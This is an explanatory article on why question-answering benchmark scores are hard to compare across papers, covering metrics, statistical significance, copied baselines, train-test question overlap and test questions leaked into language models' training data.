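# Why question-answering scores from different papers are hard to compare: contamination, model scale, compute and leaderboard selection

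## How question-answering systems are scored and compared

Question answering is a field of computing in which programs answer questions written in ordinary language. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and a scoring rule that represents a task and gives a research community a shared basis for comparing models. A paper on a new system usually includes a table comparing its scores on a few benchmarks with those of earlier systems. The scores may come from papers written years apart, and whether a gap between two of them is meaningful depends on how each team produced its score.

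### The kinds of task

In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage along with the question. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph, so the system only has to find the right words there.

Open-domain question answering takes the passage away. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) reused SQuAD's questions without their paragraphs and left the system with about five million Wikipedia articles to search. Such a collection of searchable text is a corpus, and most open-domain systems have two parts for dealing with it: a retriever, which finds promising passages, and a reader, which draws the answer out of them. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain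 Question Answering*, give a compact formula for the arrangement. They cut Wikipedia into some 13 million blocks and score each candidate answer s in block b, for question q, as

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q)

The first term scores the block, the second scores the answer within it, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest sum. If the retriever misses every useful block, the reader has no useful text to draw an answer from.

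A closed-book system answers questions without looking anything up. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained Google's language model T5 further on questions and answers alone, so any facts had to come from the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They compare this set-up to a closed-book exam and ordinary open-domain question answering to an open-book one.

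More recent systems search in several rounds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes how the published system Search-R1 issues a query, reads the retrieved passages, refines the query and eventually answers. Some of these search agents use a fixed copy of Wikipedia, while others use the live web, where the text changes from day to day.

On a multiple-choice test, the system only picks one of the given options. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, compared with close to zero on free-text questions.

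### The benchmarks and their question sets

Six benchmarks recur in the literature on these comparisons.

| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, open-domain form | Google searches | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA, open-domain form | trivia and quiz websites | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 |
| WebQuestions | Google search suggestions | 3,417 | 361 | 2,032 |
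| HotpotQA | online workers shown Wikipedia passages | 90,564 | 7,405 | 7,405 in each of two sets |
| MMLU | exam and practice questions | none | 1,540, plus five worked examples per subject | 14,079 |
| GPQA Diamond | specialists in biology, physics and chemistry | none | none | 198 |

Systems learn from the training set. Researchers use the development set to choose between settings, and they should use the test set only to compute the final score.

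Natural Questions is much larger in its original form, with about 307,000 training questions and 8,000 each for development and test, according to *PiCA* (2026), a paper on search agents. Lee and colleagues made the open-domain version by keeping only questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or word pieces) and removing the Wikipedia page that came with each. One of the remaining questions is what the "zip" in zip code stands for. Joshi, Choi and colleagues introduced TriviaQA in *TriviaQA* (2017) as a reading-comprehension benchmark, and also released an unfiltered set of 110,495 question-answer pairs for open-domain work.

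HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages. One example in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) asks for the former band of a musician, identified only as the member of another band who died just before an album came out. The benchmark has two settings, and a "HotpotQA score" can come from either. In one, the system gets ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. In the other, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

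The two multiple-choice benchmarks mostly test general-purpose models. MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020) covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of a set of 448 science questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question was included if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts failed, despite having web access and spending over half an hour per question on average.

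Some benchmark makers keep the test answers private and run a leaderboard, a public ranking of scores. According to *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020), researchers can get a HotpotQA test score only by submitting their model. Natural Questions and TriviaQA also have private test sets, but Roberts and colleagues report that open-domain papers normally use the public development questions and call them the test set. They warn that this encourages researchers to gradually fit their systems to a public set. Their best model scored 61.6% on the official TriviaQA test and 51.9% on the development questions, so two papers' TriviaQA scores can differ by almost ten points just because they used different questions.

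### Exact match and other metrics

Free-text benchmarks need a rule for deciding when an answer is right. The usual one is exact match. The scoring program converts the system's answer and the reference answers to lower case, strips punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and surplus spaces, and then checks whether the strings are identical:

exact match = (questions where the normalised answer equals any normalised reference answer) ÷ (all questions)

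"The Zone Improvement Plan." therefore counts as a match for "zone improvement plan". A correct answer in other words counts as wrong.

SQuAD papers often also report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It balances the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer against the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored human answers to SQuAD's test questions, the same answers got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1.

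An average over several benchmarks also depends on how it is calculated. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) pools all the questions, dividing total matches by total questions, while other papers may average the benchmark scores themselves. If a system scored 40% on Natural Questions and 60% on TriviaQA, its plain average would be 50%, but its pooled average would be about 55%, because TriviaQA has three times as many test questions.

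### Baselines, and why papers copy their scores

A baseline is a system that researchers compare a new one with. A task-specific baseline is built or trained for question answering, or for one kind of it, unlike a general-purpose model. In the MMLU paper, for example, UnifiedQA had extra training on earlier question-answering datasets, while GPT-3, a general-purpose model, did not.

Researchers can run the baseline themselves or copy its score from an earlier paper, and copying is common. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly released language models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while eight reran the rival models under one set-up. Language models coded the reports and no human has checked the results, though the two main coders agreed well on these items. The reports concern language models in general,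 so the proportions may differ for question-answering papers.

A paper may copy a rival system's published score because rerunning the system is too expensive or because nobody outside the original team can run it. Even a system that can be run may not fit the new paper's experimental setup. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) lists published scores for two rival methods without reproducing them, explaining that the methods depend on their own software pipelines or underlying models. Because it states openly that the scores are copied, readers can at least check the conditions behind them.

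Rerunning baselines has a weakness too, because the people doing it want their own system to win. *LODESTAR* (2026) addresses this worry for three rival methods that needed their own training by rerunning the stored versions on different hardware, which gave identical scores. This shows that the runs are repeatable, but not that the methods were trained as well as their inventors would have trained them. Figures from a neighbouring field support the worry. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers in its collection include at least one result for a method that had already scored significantly better in another paper.

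### Chance error

Suppose both scores are sound. They still carry chance error, because the benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions somebody could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error and the 95% margin are

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

margin = 1.96 × standard error

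A score of 50% on the 3,610 open-domain test questions of Natural Questions has a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 3,610), or 0.0083, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points either way. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same score has a margin of about 7 points, or 14 questions. The margin shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%, but at 90% on GPQA Diamond it is still about 4 points.

The gap between two systems' scores has a wider margin of error than either score, because both scores are uncertain. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two systems scoring near 50%, that standard error is about 1.2 points on Natural Questions and 5 points on GPQA Diamond, which gives 95% margins of about 2.3 points and nearly 10 points.

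The errors are usually not independent, though. Both systems face the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing the systems question by question. The standard choice for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of questions that only system A gets right and c the number that only system B gets right. In the version that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, the statistic is

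χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, drop out, since they carry no information about which system is better.

In an invented example, system A answers 1,850 of the 3,610 questions correctly and system B answers 1,805, a gap of 1.2 points. If A alone is right on 170 questions and B alone on 125, the statistic is 44² ÷ 295, or 6.6, and the gap is significant. If the scores are the same but the systems disagree far more often, with A alone right on 600 questions and B alone on 555, the statistic falls to 1.7 and the gap could easily be chance.

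When b and c are small, researchers use an exact version of the test that treats each disagreement as a coin toss, as *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) does. Even a paired test often finds no significant difference on small benchmarks. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, the top two models scored 20.1% and 18.4% on 268 questions, a gap of about five questions, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.243.

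A paired test needs the right-or-wrong record for every question, which a score copied from another paper doesn't include. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models, but had to use the weaker unpaired test because only the overall accuracies were public. After a correction for the 36 possible pairings, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. Records for each question might have settled some of those three.

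Training the same system again from a different random starting point can change its score, and McNemar's test on one run of each system doesn't measure this variation. Türkoğlu found that only four of the 40 reports stated more than one training run or gave a spread across runs.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison is fair when only the thing being compared differs. If other things differ too, a significance test can show that a gap is probably real, but not what caused it. *HindSearch* (2026), a paper on search agents, says all methods should use the same underlying model, retriever, corpus, number of passages per search and training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that the baseline should get at least as much tuning as the new method, and that authors should state how much each one got.

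Someone choosing a system to use may only need to know which one answers more questions correctly, and a comparison of complete systems can show this if the test conditions match. A researcher who wants to know whether a new retriever helps has to keep everything else fixed. Problems arise when a paper uses a comparison of complete systems as evidence that a single component helps.

Many conditions can differ between two published scores. One model may have been exposed to the test questions or answers before or during the test, which is known as contamination. The systems may search different corpora, or the same corpus cut into different passages. Model scale, usually the number of parameters, can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, as can the token budget, the most text a model may generate for one question. The tuning budget, the number of settings or variants the authors tried before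 reporting a score, is often unreported. One paper may use exact match as its metric and another something more lenient. Authors also choose which run to publish, so a score may be the best of many rather than a typical one. Papers seldom control all of these differences. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites a survey of 212 papers on language models in which only 20.7% controlled variation in things like prompt wording and generation settings well enough for a fair comparison.

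## Test questions repeated in the training data of open-domain benchmarks

Contamination can come from a benchmark's own training set. The standard versions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions each split one pool of questions at random into training, development and test sets. If two people asked the same thing in slightly different words, one version may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. A system that memorised the training version can then answer the test version without searching. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often this happens in the three benchmarks and scored seven systems separately on repeated and new questions.

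### Counting the repeats

A program alone could find repeated answers. It normalised all the reference answers in the way exact match does, and counted a test question if any of its reference answers was also a reference answer in the training set, even if the two questions were about entirely different things.

Software misses some paraphrases and wrongly flags other pairs, so Lewis and colleagues had people identify the repeated questions. They drew 1,000 test questions at random from each benchmark. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions whose answers matched, contained or formed part of the test answer. Three expert annotators then marked the test question as repeated if a listed training question was a paraphrase with the same answer. On 100 examples that two annotators labelled, they agreed 93% of the time.

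| Benchmark | Test questions with a repeated answer | Test questions with a repeated question | Reference answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% | 1.2 |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | 13.7 |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | 2.4 |

One test question in Natural Questions is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The answer to both is Jason Marsden. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and five required more understanding. Repeated test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training set, so a system had several chances to learn the answer.

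TriviaQA's share of repeated answers is high partly because its long lists of accepted answers make a match more likely. The shares of repeated questions come from samples of 1,000, so they have a margin of error of about 3 points. They are also lower bounds, because the annotators did not see duplicates whose recorded answers were worded too differently to match.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

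Lewis and colleagues divided the test questions into three subsets:

- **Repeated question:** the training set contains a paraphrase with the same answer.
- **Repeated answer only:** the question is new, but its answer occurs in the training set, so a system could get it right by choosing among answers it has already seen.
- **No overlap:** neither the question nor the answer occurs in the training set.

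Three of the seven systems search Wikipedia. DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) finds passages and extracts a stretch of text as the answer. RAG (Retrieval-Augmented Generation) trains its retriever together with a model that writes the answer. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) gives 100 passages at once to a T5 model. Two others are closed-book: the 11-billion-parameter T5 of Roberts and colleagues, and BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters.

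The remaining two find the training question most similar to the test question and return its answer. One measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight. The other compares numerical representations of the questions produced by DPR's retriever.

These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in per cent:

| System | Type | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
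|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | retrieval | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | retrieval | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | retrieval | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup by learned similarity | nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup by shared words | nearest neighbour | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

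The lookup systems score zero without overlap by construction, since they can only return training answers.

The subsets make up about 32.5%, 31.1% and 36.4% of the test set, so the overall scores can be roughly rebuilt from the parts. For T5-11B:

0.325 × 77.2 + 0.311 × 22.2 + 0.364 × 9.4 = 25.1 + 6.9 + 3.4 = 35.4

This is close to the published 36.6. By the same calculation, repeated questions accounted for about 71% of T5-11B's correct answers, 86% of BART's, 54% of RAG's and 46% of FiD's.

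### What overlap does to a comparison

BART and the better lookup table score about the same overall, at 26.5% and 26.7%. On TriviaQA the lookup table is ahead, 28.9% to 26.7%. A paper that reported only BART's overall score would give the impression that the model had learned a fair number of facts, but a system can reach a similar score by storing the training set and matching questions to it.

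The closed-book model T5-11B beats RAG on repeated questions, 77.2% to 70.7%, but trails it on questions with no overlap with the training data, 9.4% to 24.8%. Overall, T5-11B trails by 7.9 points, about half the gap on questions with no overlap. The overall scores would therefore make T5-11B look too good to someone deciding whether a large model can do without a search component.

T5-11B's lead on repeated questions is less certain than its deficit elsewhere. It is based on about 325 questions, so the margin of error for the gap is nearly 7 points if the two systems' errors are independent. A larger sample supports the lead, however. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) identified 837 repeated questions in the Natural Questions test set. T5-11B scored 81.5% on them against RAG's 75.8%, and the margin of error for that gap is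 about 4 points.

T5-11B is also hard to compare with the other systems because it was trained on the development set as well as the training set, which gave it about 10% more data. Lewis and colleagues didn't check the test questions against the development set, so T5-11B may have been trained on a few of the questions they counted as new, and its 9.4% on those questions may be slightly too high. Its developers also split TriviaQA differently, so there are no TriviaQA scores for it by subset.

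On the WebQuestions test questions with no overlap, the closed-book model T5-11B scored 22.0%, about the same as the retrieval systems RAG (21.1%) and DPR (22.2%). BART, also closed-book, scored only 1.6% on the same questions. On the TriviaQA questions with no overlap, BART scored 0.8%, while the three retrieval systems scored between 29.2% and 42.8%. How much a closed-book system loses on new questions therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

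### Memorising or easier questions

A system can do better on repeated questions without having memorised them, because they may be easier. Questions that many people ask tend to be about well-known things, and Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, should be rarer among the questions with no overlap. Some of the drop in the table would therefore probably occur even in a system that had never seen the training set.

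An experiment with a closed-book BART model avoids this problem by comparing versions of one model on the same questions. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, trained BART on them together with the Natural Questions training set, and finally trained it on the Natural Questions pairs alone.

| BART, exact match on Natural Questions | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
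|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last round | 28.2 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| After the last round | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |

The overall score rose by 4.5 points, and all of the gain came from repeated questions. The model did slightly worse on new questions. In a results table, the gain would look like better question answering.

Liu and colleagues studied what makes the non-repeated test questions hard by breaking each one into its question word, verb, named entities and remaining parts. Some questions combine parts that all occur in the training set but never together in one question. Others name an entity that the training set never mentions. FiD scored 40.0% on the new combinations and 47.7% on the new entities, while T5-11B scored 17.5% and 12.6%. FiD can retrieve text about an unfamiliar entity, but T5-11B is a closed-book model and must already have been trained on text that mentions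 it. On the new combinations, 63.2% of T5-11B's answers also occurred in the training data.

The retriever does better on repeated questions too. DPR's retriever placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 89.5% of repeated questions, and for about 75% of questions with new combinations or new entities. The repeated questions may also be easier, which would explain part of this difference, but overlap clearly affects a retrieval system's overall score.

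### Whether memorising is part of the task

Real users repeat one another's questions, so a benchmark should arguably reward a system for remembering them. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) deliberately selected popular questions, keeping only Google queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short period. Storing answers to such questions saves work for a search service.

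The PAQ project's system, RePAQ, searches the 65 million generated pairs and the training questions for the closest match to the question asked, and returns the stored answer. It scored 47.7% on Natural Questions, above RAG's 44.5%. When RePAQ was set up to pass questions with doubtful matches to FiD, RePAQ answered 57% of the questions itself, and the combined system was about twice as fast as FiD alone and one point more accurate. RePAQ also scored 26.0% on questions with no overlap, against RAG's 24.8%, because its store covers far more than the training set.

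This is a good argument for storing answers, but it doesn't make the overlap in a benchmark harmless. The 32.5% doesn't measure how often real users' questions repeat, because the dataset left out questions that only one person asked, and the random split means that the training and test questions come from the same period. A service that opens later will get questions about films and elections that nobody had asked about when its training data was collected. The case for accepting overlap is weaker still for TriviaQA, because its questions come from quiz websites and the repeats are little evidence of what people want to know.

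Memorised answers can fairly count when someone is choosing between complete question-answering services for users whose questions resemble those in the test set. But when a paper uses the score as evidence for a new retriever, reader or training method, readers may mistake a gain on repeated questions for an improvement in finding or understanding information. To tell the two apart, they need separate scores for repeated questions and the rest.

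### Search agents that train on Natural Questions

Training on Natural Questions is still standard practice for the search agents of 2026. *HindSearch* trained its agent on about 169,000 questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA training sets, then tested it on both benchmarks and five others. *SE-Search* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same training sets and benchmarks. *HindSearch* marks the two benchmarks that supplied training data but reports a single score for each, which combines test questions repeated in the training data with new ones.

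*HindSearch* offers an argument against memorisation. Its agent beat the earlier agent Search-R1 by an average of 5.85 points on the two benchmarks it trained on and 5.80 points on the five others. These similar gains are decent evidence that the lead over Search-R1 doesn't come from overlap between training and test questions. But Search-R1 trained on the same questions, so both agents could benefit equally from repeats. The gains therefore don't show how much of either agent's score on Natural Questions comes from overlap, and they don't help in comparisons with systems that never trained on that dataset.

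One baseline in the same table suggests that the effect could be large. A language model that trained on the questions and answers, then answered without searching, improved from 10.6% to 24.9% on Natural Questions. Its score rose by 3.7 points on HotpotQA, the other source of training questions, and barely changed on TriviaQA and PopQA (another set of factual questions). It gained 0.4 to 8.8 points on the remaining three benchmarks, with the largest gain on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Memorised repeats could explain the jump on Natural Questions, but the model may also have learned the short answer style that exact match rewards there.

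*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) removed test questions that repeated training questions before testing. For each test question, software picked out the most similar training questions, and a language model judged whether any of them asked for the same fact. Although training used only 10,000 questions, about an eighth of the Natural Questions training set, this check removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions. It also removed 511 of TriviaQA's 11,313.

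On the filtered Natural Questions test, ordinary training on the correct answers raised the score of a closed-book seven-billion-parameter model only from 21.4% to 23.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct answer it produces, raised it to 34.1%. So training on a benchmark can improve answers to new questions, and a gain on Natural Questions doesn't necessarily mean the model has memorised answers. These scores can't be compared directly with those in *HindSearch*, because the model was larger, the training set was smaller, and a language model marked the answers instead of exact match.

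*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared Search-R1's 169,615 training examples with all 51,713 test questions in the seven benchmarks and found that 1,108 of the test questions (2.1%) were repeated. A test question counted as repeated if some training question shared an accepted answer with it and the words common to both questions made up at least 60% of all the distinct words in the two.

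That figure is lower than the 32.5% that human annotators found in Natural Questions, but the two measure different things. Natural Questions supplies only 7% of the pooled test questions, and five of the seven benchmarks supplied no training questions. If all 1,108 repeats were in Natural Questions, they would make up 31% of its test set. The true share must be lower if HotpotQA accounts for some of them, and Qian and colleagues give no breakdown. Counting shared words also misses freer paraphrases. For example, the human annotators matched "who has scored more goals in the premier league" with "most goals scored by a premier league player", although the word overlap is only about a third.

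The same paper introduces Dr. Free, an agent trained on questions generated from a database of facts. By the same measure, only 25 of the 51,713 test questions had a counterpart in its training data. The smaller version of Dr. Free, with three billion parameters, had a higher average exact-match score over three training runs than Search-R1's published score on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, where Dr. Free scored 37.7% and Search-R1 scored 39.7%. Overlap between training and test questions would produce this pattern, although Search-R1 may also have gained from practice on the benchmark's style of question.

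### Overlap in newer benchmarks

Few recent papers report scores both with and without the repeated questions, but *FlexiSLM* (2026), which is about a model that answers spoken questions, does. Exact copies of training prompts made up 20.0% of the Llama Questions test set and 36.4% of SD-QA. Removing them lowered the overall score of most systems in the comparison but left the ranking unchanged. According to the paper, the scores probably fell because the removed prompts were common factual questions, which were easy for the models.

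*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) groups medical test questions by how many linked facts each one shares with a training question. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions that shared no facts and 78.4% on those that shared a full chain of three, so there was no sign that familiar facts helped. The 78.4% is a rough figure because only 1% of the test questions shared a full chain of three.

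For benchmarks whose questions combine several facts, researchers have mostly measured how many passages the training and validation sets share. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) found that 61.7% of the passages in HotpotQA's validation set also occur in its training data, but that only 18.0% of the pairs of passages that its questions link do. In MuSiQue, another such benchmark, *ChainCheck* (2026) found that only 58.9% of the validation questions rely entirely on documents absent from the training set.

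Passages can also recur across benchmarks. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) took its training data from Natural Questions and searched other benchmarks for sentences of at least eight words that also appeared in that data. After it removed exact copies of questions and passages, 29.5% of HotpotQA's question groups and 97.8% of MuSiQue's still contained a shared sentence. A group counts if any one of its passages matches, and only 26.6% of MuSiQue's individual passages did. These percentages aren't comparable with the 32.5% for Natural Questions, because seeing a passage in training helps a system much less than seeing the question with its answer. They do mean that a benchmark that supplied no training questions may still contain text from the training data.

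Some developers now check their training questions against the test benchmarks. *SciResearcher* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific questions, reports no pair of training and test questions above its similarity threshold. It notes that such a check can't rule out overlap through web sources or through the much larger body of text used to pretrain the underlying language model.

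## Language models that reproduce benchmark questions

Developers pretrain language models on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and that text may include a benchmark's test questions. Outsiders usually can't search it because most developers don't publish it, but they can examine what the finished model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) describes models that write out a benchmark's test questions, with the correct answers, when the prompt contains neither.

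### Letting a model write past its answer

The experiment used base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples, followed by a test question in the same format. The model only continues text, so after answering, it will often write another question and answer. Testing software normally cuts the text off before that happens.

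Qin and colleagues tested four models on 20 benchmarks: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. They turned off the rules that stop a model's output, so each model wrote until it reached a fixed limit, which was 1,024 tokens on most benchmarks. The models are similar in size. According to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a Chinese news report on ERNIE's release, they have 280 to 310 billion parameters and use 13 to 21 billion of them for each token.

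In one output, ERNIE reproduced questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of elementary science questions. The prompt contained five solved examples and a question about saving money for a holiday. ERNIE answered that question, then wrote out more of the test set in its original order, starting with questions about where fog is likely and what predators eat. Of the next 15 questions it wrote, 14 matched the benchmark completely.

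The matching rule is strict. A multiple-choice question counts as leaked only if one generated item contains the full question, all the options and the correct answer. Differences in capital letters, spacing and the order of the options don't matter, but a paraphrase fails. The rule ignores questions that were already in the prompt. These are the shares of each test set that the four models reproduced, for six question-answering benchmarks:

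| Benchmark | Test questions | ERNIE | MiMo | DeepSeek | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 85.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA (full set) | 448 | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 6.9% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 12,032 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA | 17,944 | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | <0.1% |

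Chance can't explain ERNIE's results on OpenBookQA and GPQA. A model might guess one question on a familiar subject, but not hundreds word for word with all their options. The zeros are weaker evidence because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a zero only means that the test found no match. The length limit was also 4,096 tokens for GPQA but only 256 for MMLU, so some long MMLU questions may not have fitted with their four options.

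ERNIE had the highest TriviaQA score of the four models, 88.9%, with almost no sign of leakage. Many questions are repeated between TriviaQA's own training and test sets, but that is a separate problem that this experiment didn't test for.

The outputs don't show how the questions got into ERNIE's training data. Because ERNIE produced them in test-set order, the data probably included copies of whole test files, not just single questions quoted on web pages. Baidu may have included the files deliberately or collected them by accident with other data. Single questions also appear online, though. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found substantial matching text and the correct answer for 13.8% of them.

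Baidu had compared ERNIE with these same three rivals when it released the model on 5 November. 智东西 reported Baidu's claim that ERNIE led models of its size, especially in reasoning, code, academic subjects and long texts. Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly to the leakage findings.

### The Anti-Hack score

Finding leaked questions doesn't show how much they raised a score. To estimate this, Qin and colleagues ran the benchmarks again in the normal way and marked every leaked question wrong, whatever the model had answered. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

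Anti-Hack score = (correct answers to questions not found to have leaked) ÷ (all questions)

On GPQA, for example, ERNIE answered 265 of the 448 questions correctly, or 59.2%, but 118 of those correct answers were to leaked questions. Counting only the other 147 correct answers lowers the score to 32.8% of the 448 questions.

Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the scores are:

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Loss |
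|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and question answering accounts for only part of the 16.62-point drop in its average. HumanEval (164 programming tasks), OpenBookQA, and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) account for about three quarters of the drop. These benchmarks are small, but the average gives every benchmark equal weight.

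ERNIE's last place doesn't necessarily make it the weakest of the four models, because a model gets no credit for a leaked question even if it knows the answer without having memorised it. Since 85.4% of OpenBookQA was leaked for ERNIE, it could have scored at most 14.6% on that benchmark, even with perfect answers. DeepSeek, with no leaks found, kept its score of 95.8%.

The published figures also let readers calculate the model's accuracy on the questions that the experiment didn't find to have leaked, by dividing the number of those questions it answered correctly by their total number.

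| Benchmark | ERNIE on leaked questions | ERNIE on the rest | The other three, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.8% | 97.3% | 88.4–95.8% |
| GPQA (full set) | 76.1% | 50.2% | 47.5–50.9% |
| MMLU | about 92% | 86.5% | 81.1–84.7% |

On GPQA, ERNIE originally led by more than eight points, but it is level with its rivals on the remaining questions, so the leak very probably produced that lead. It stays ahead on MMLU and OpenBookQA. The same calculation over all 20 benchmarks gives average scores of about 84 for ERNIE, 80 for MiMo and Hy3, and 78 for DeepSeek, which is the original order.

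This second calculation is too generous to ERNIE, however, because the remaining questions may be contaminated too. If a model saw a whole test file in training, it probably saw even the questions it failed to write out. The remaining OpenBookQA set also has only 73 questions. It is therefore unclear whether ERNIE leads the other models, as its published scores suggest, or trails them, as its Anti-Hack score suggests.

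The Anti-Hack score is a lower bound only with respect to the questions found to have leaked, because leaked questions that the strict rule misses still receive full credit. This effect can be large. HumanEval+ has the same 164 programming tasks as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ task descriptions, but only 6.1% of them with that benchmark's own solution. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.7% on HumanEval+, compared with 3.7% on HumanEval.

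Qin and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, which requires a model to reproduce only the question. Under this rule, ERNIE's leaked share rises from 34.6% to 44.6% on GPQA and from 6.9% to 11.3% on MMLU. Its average Anti-Hack score falls to 60.93, but the ranking of the four models doesn't change.

The rule can also count questions that didn't leak. WinoGrande, a benchmark about ambiguous pronouns, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can write the other without having been trained on it. The rule counts between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but still deduct them. These deductions account for about a third of the small loss for DeepSeek and Hy3.

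### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open language model for German and English. Its training data included reworded GPQA questions, which the strict rule would not catch. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) initially reported that the model scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The consortium had published much of the training data, and members of the public found the reworded questions there, in English and in machine-translated German.

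The consortium confirmed the finding. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains that one dataset, QA-base, was meant to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has only a test set, but the website that hosts it labels the file "train" by default. The consortium's software chose files by their labels, so it paraphrased the test questions and added them to the training data. The same mistake added three other benchmarks to the training data, but the consortium did not use them to evaluate the model.

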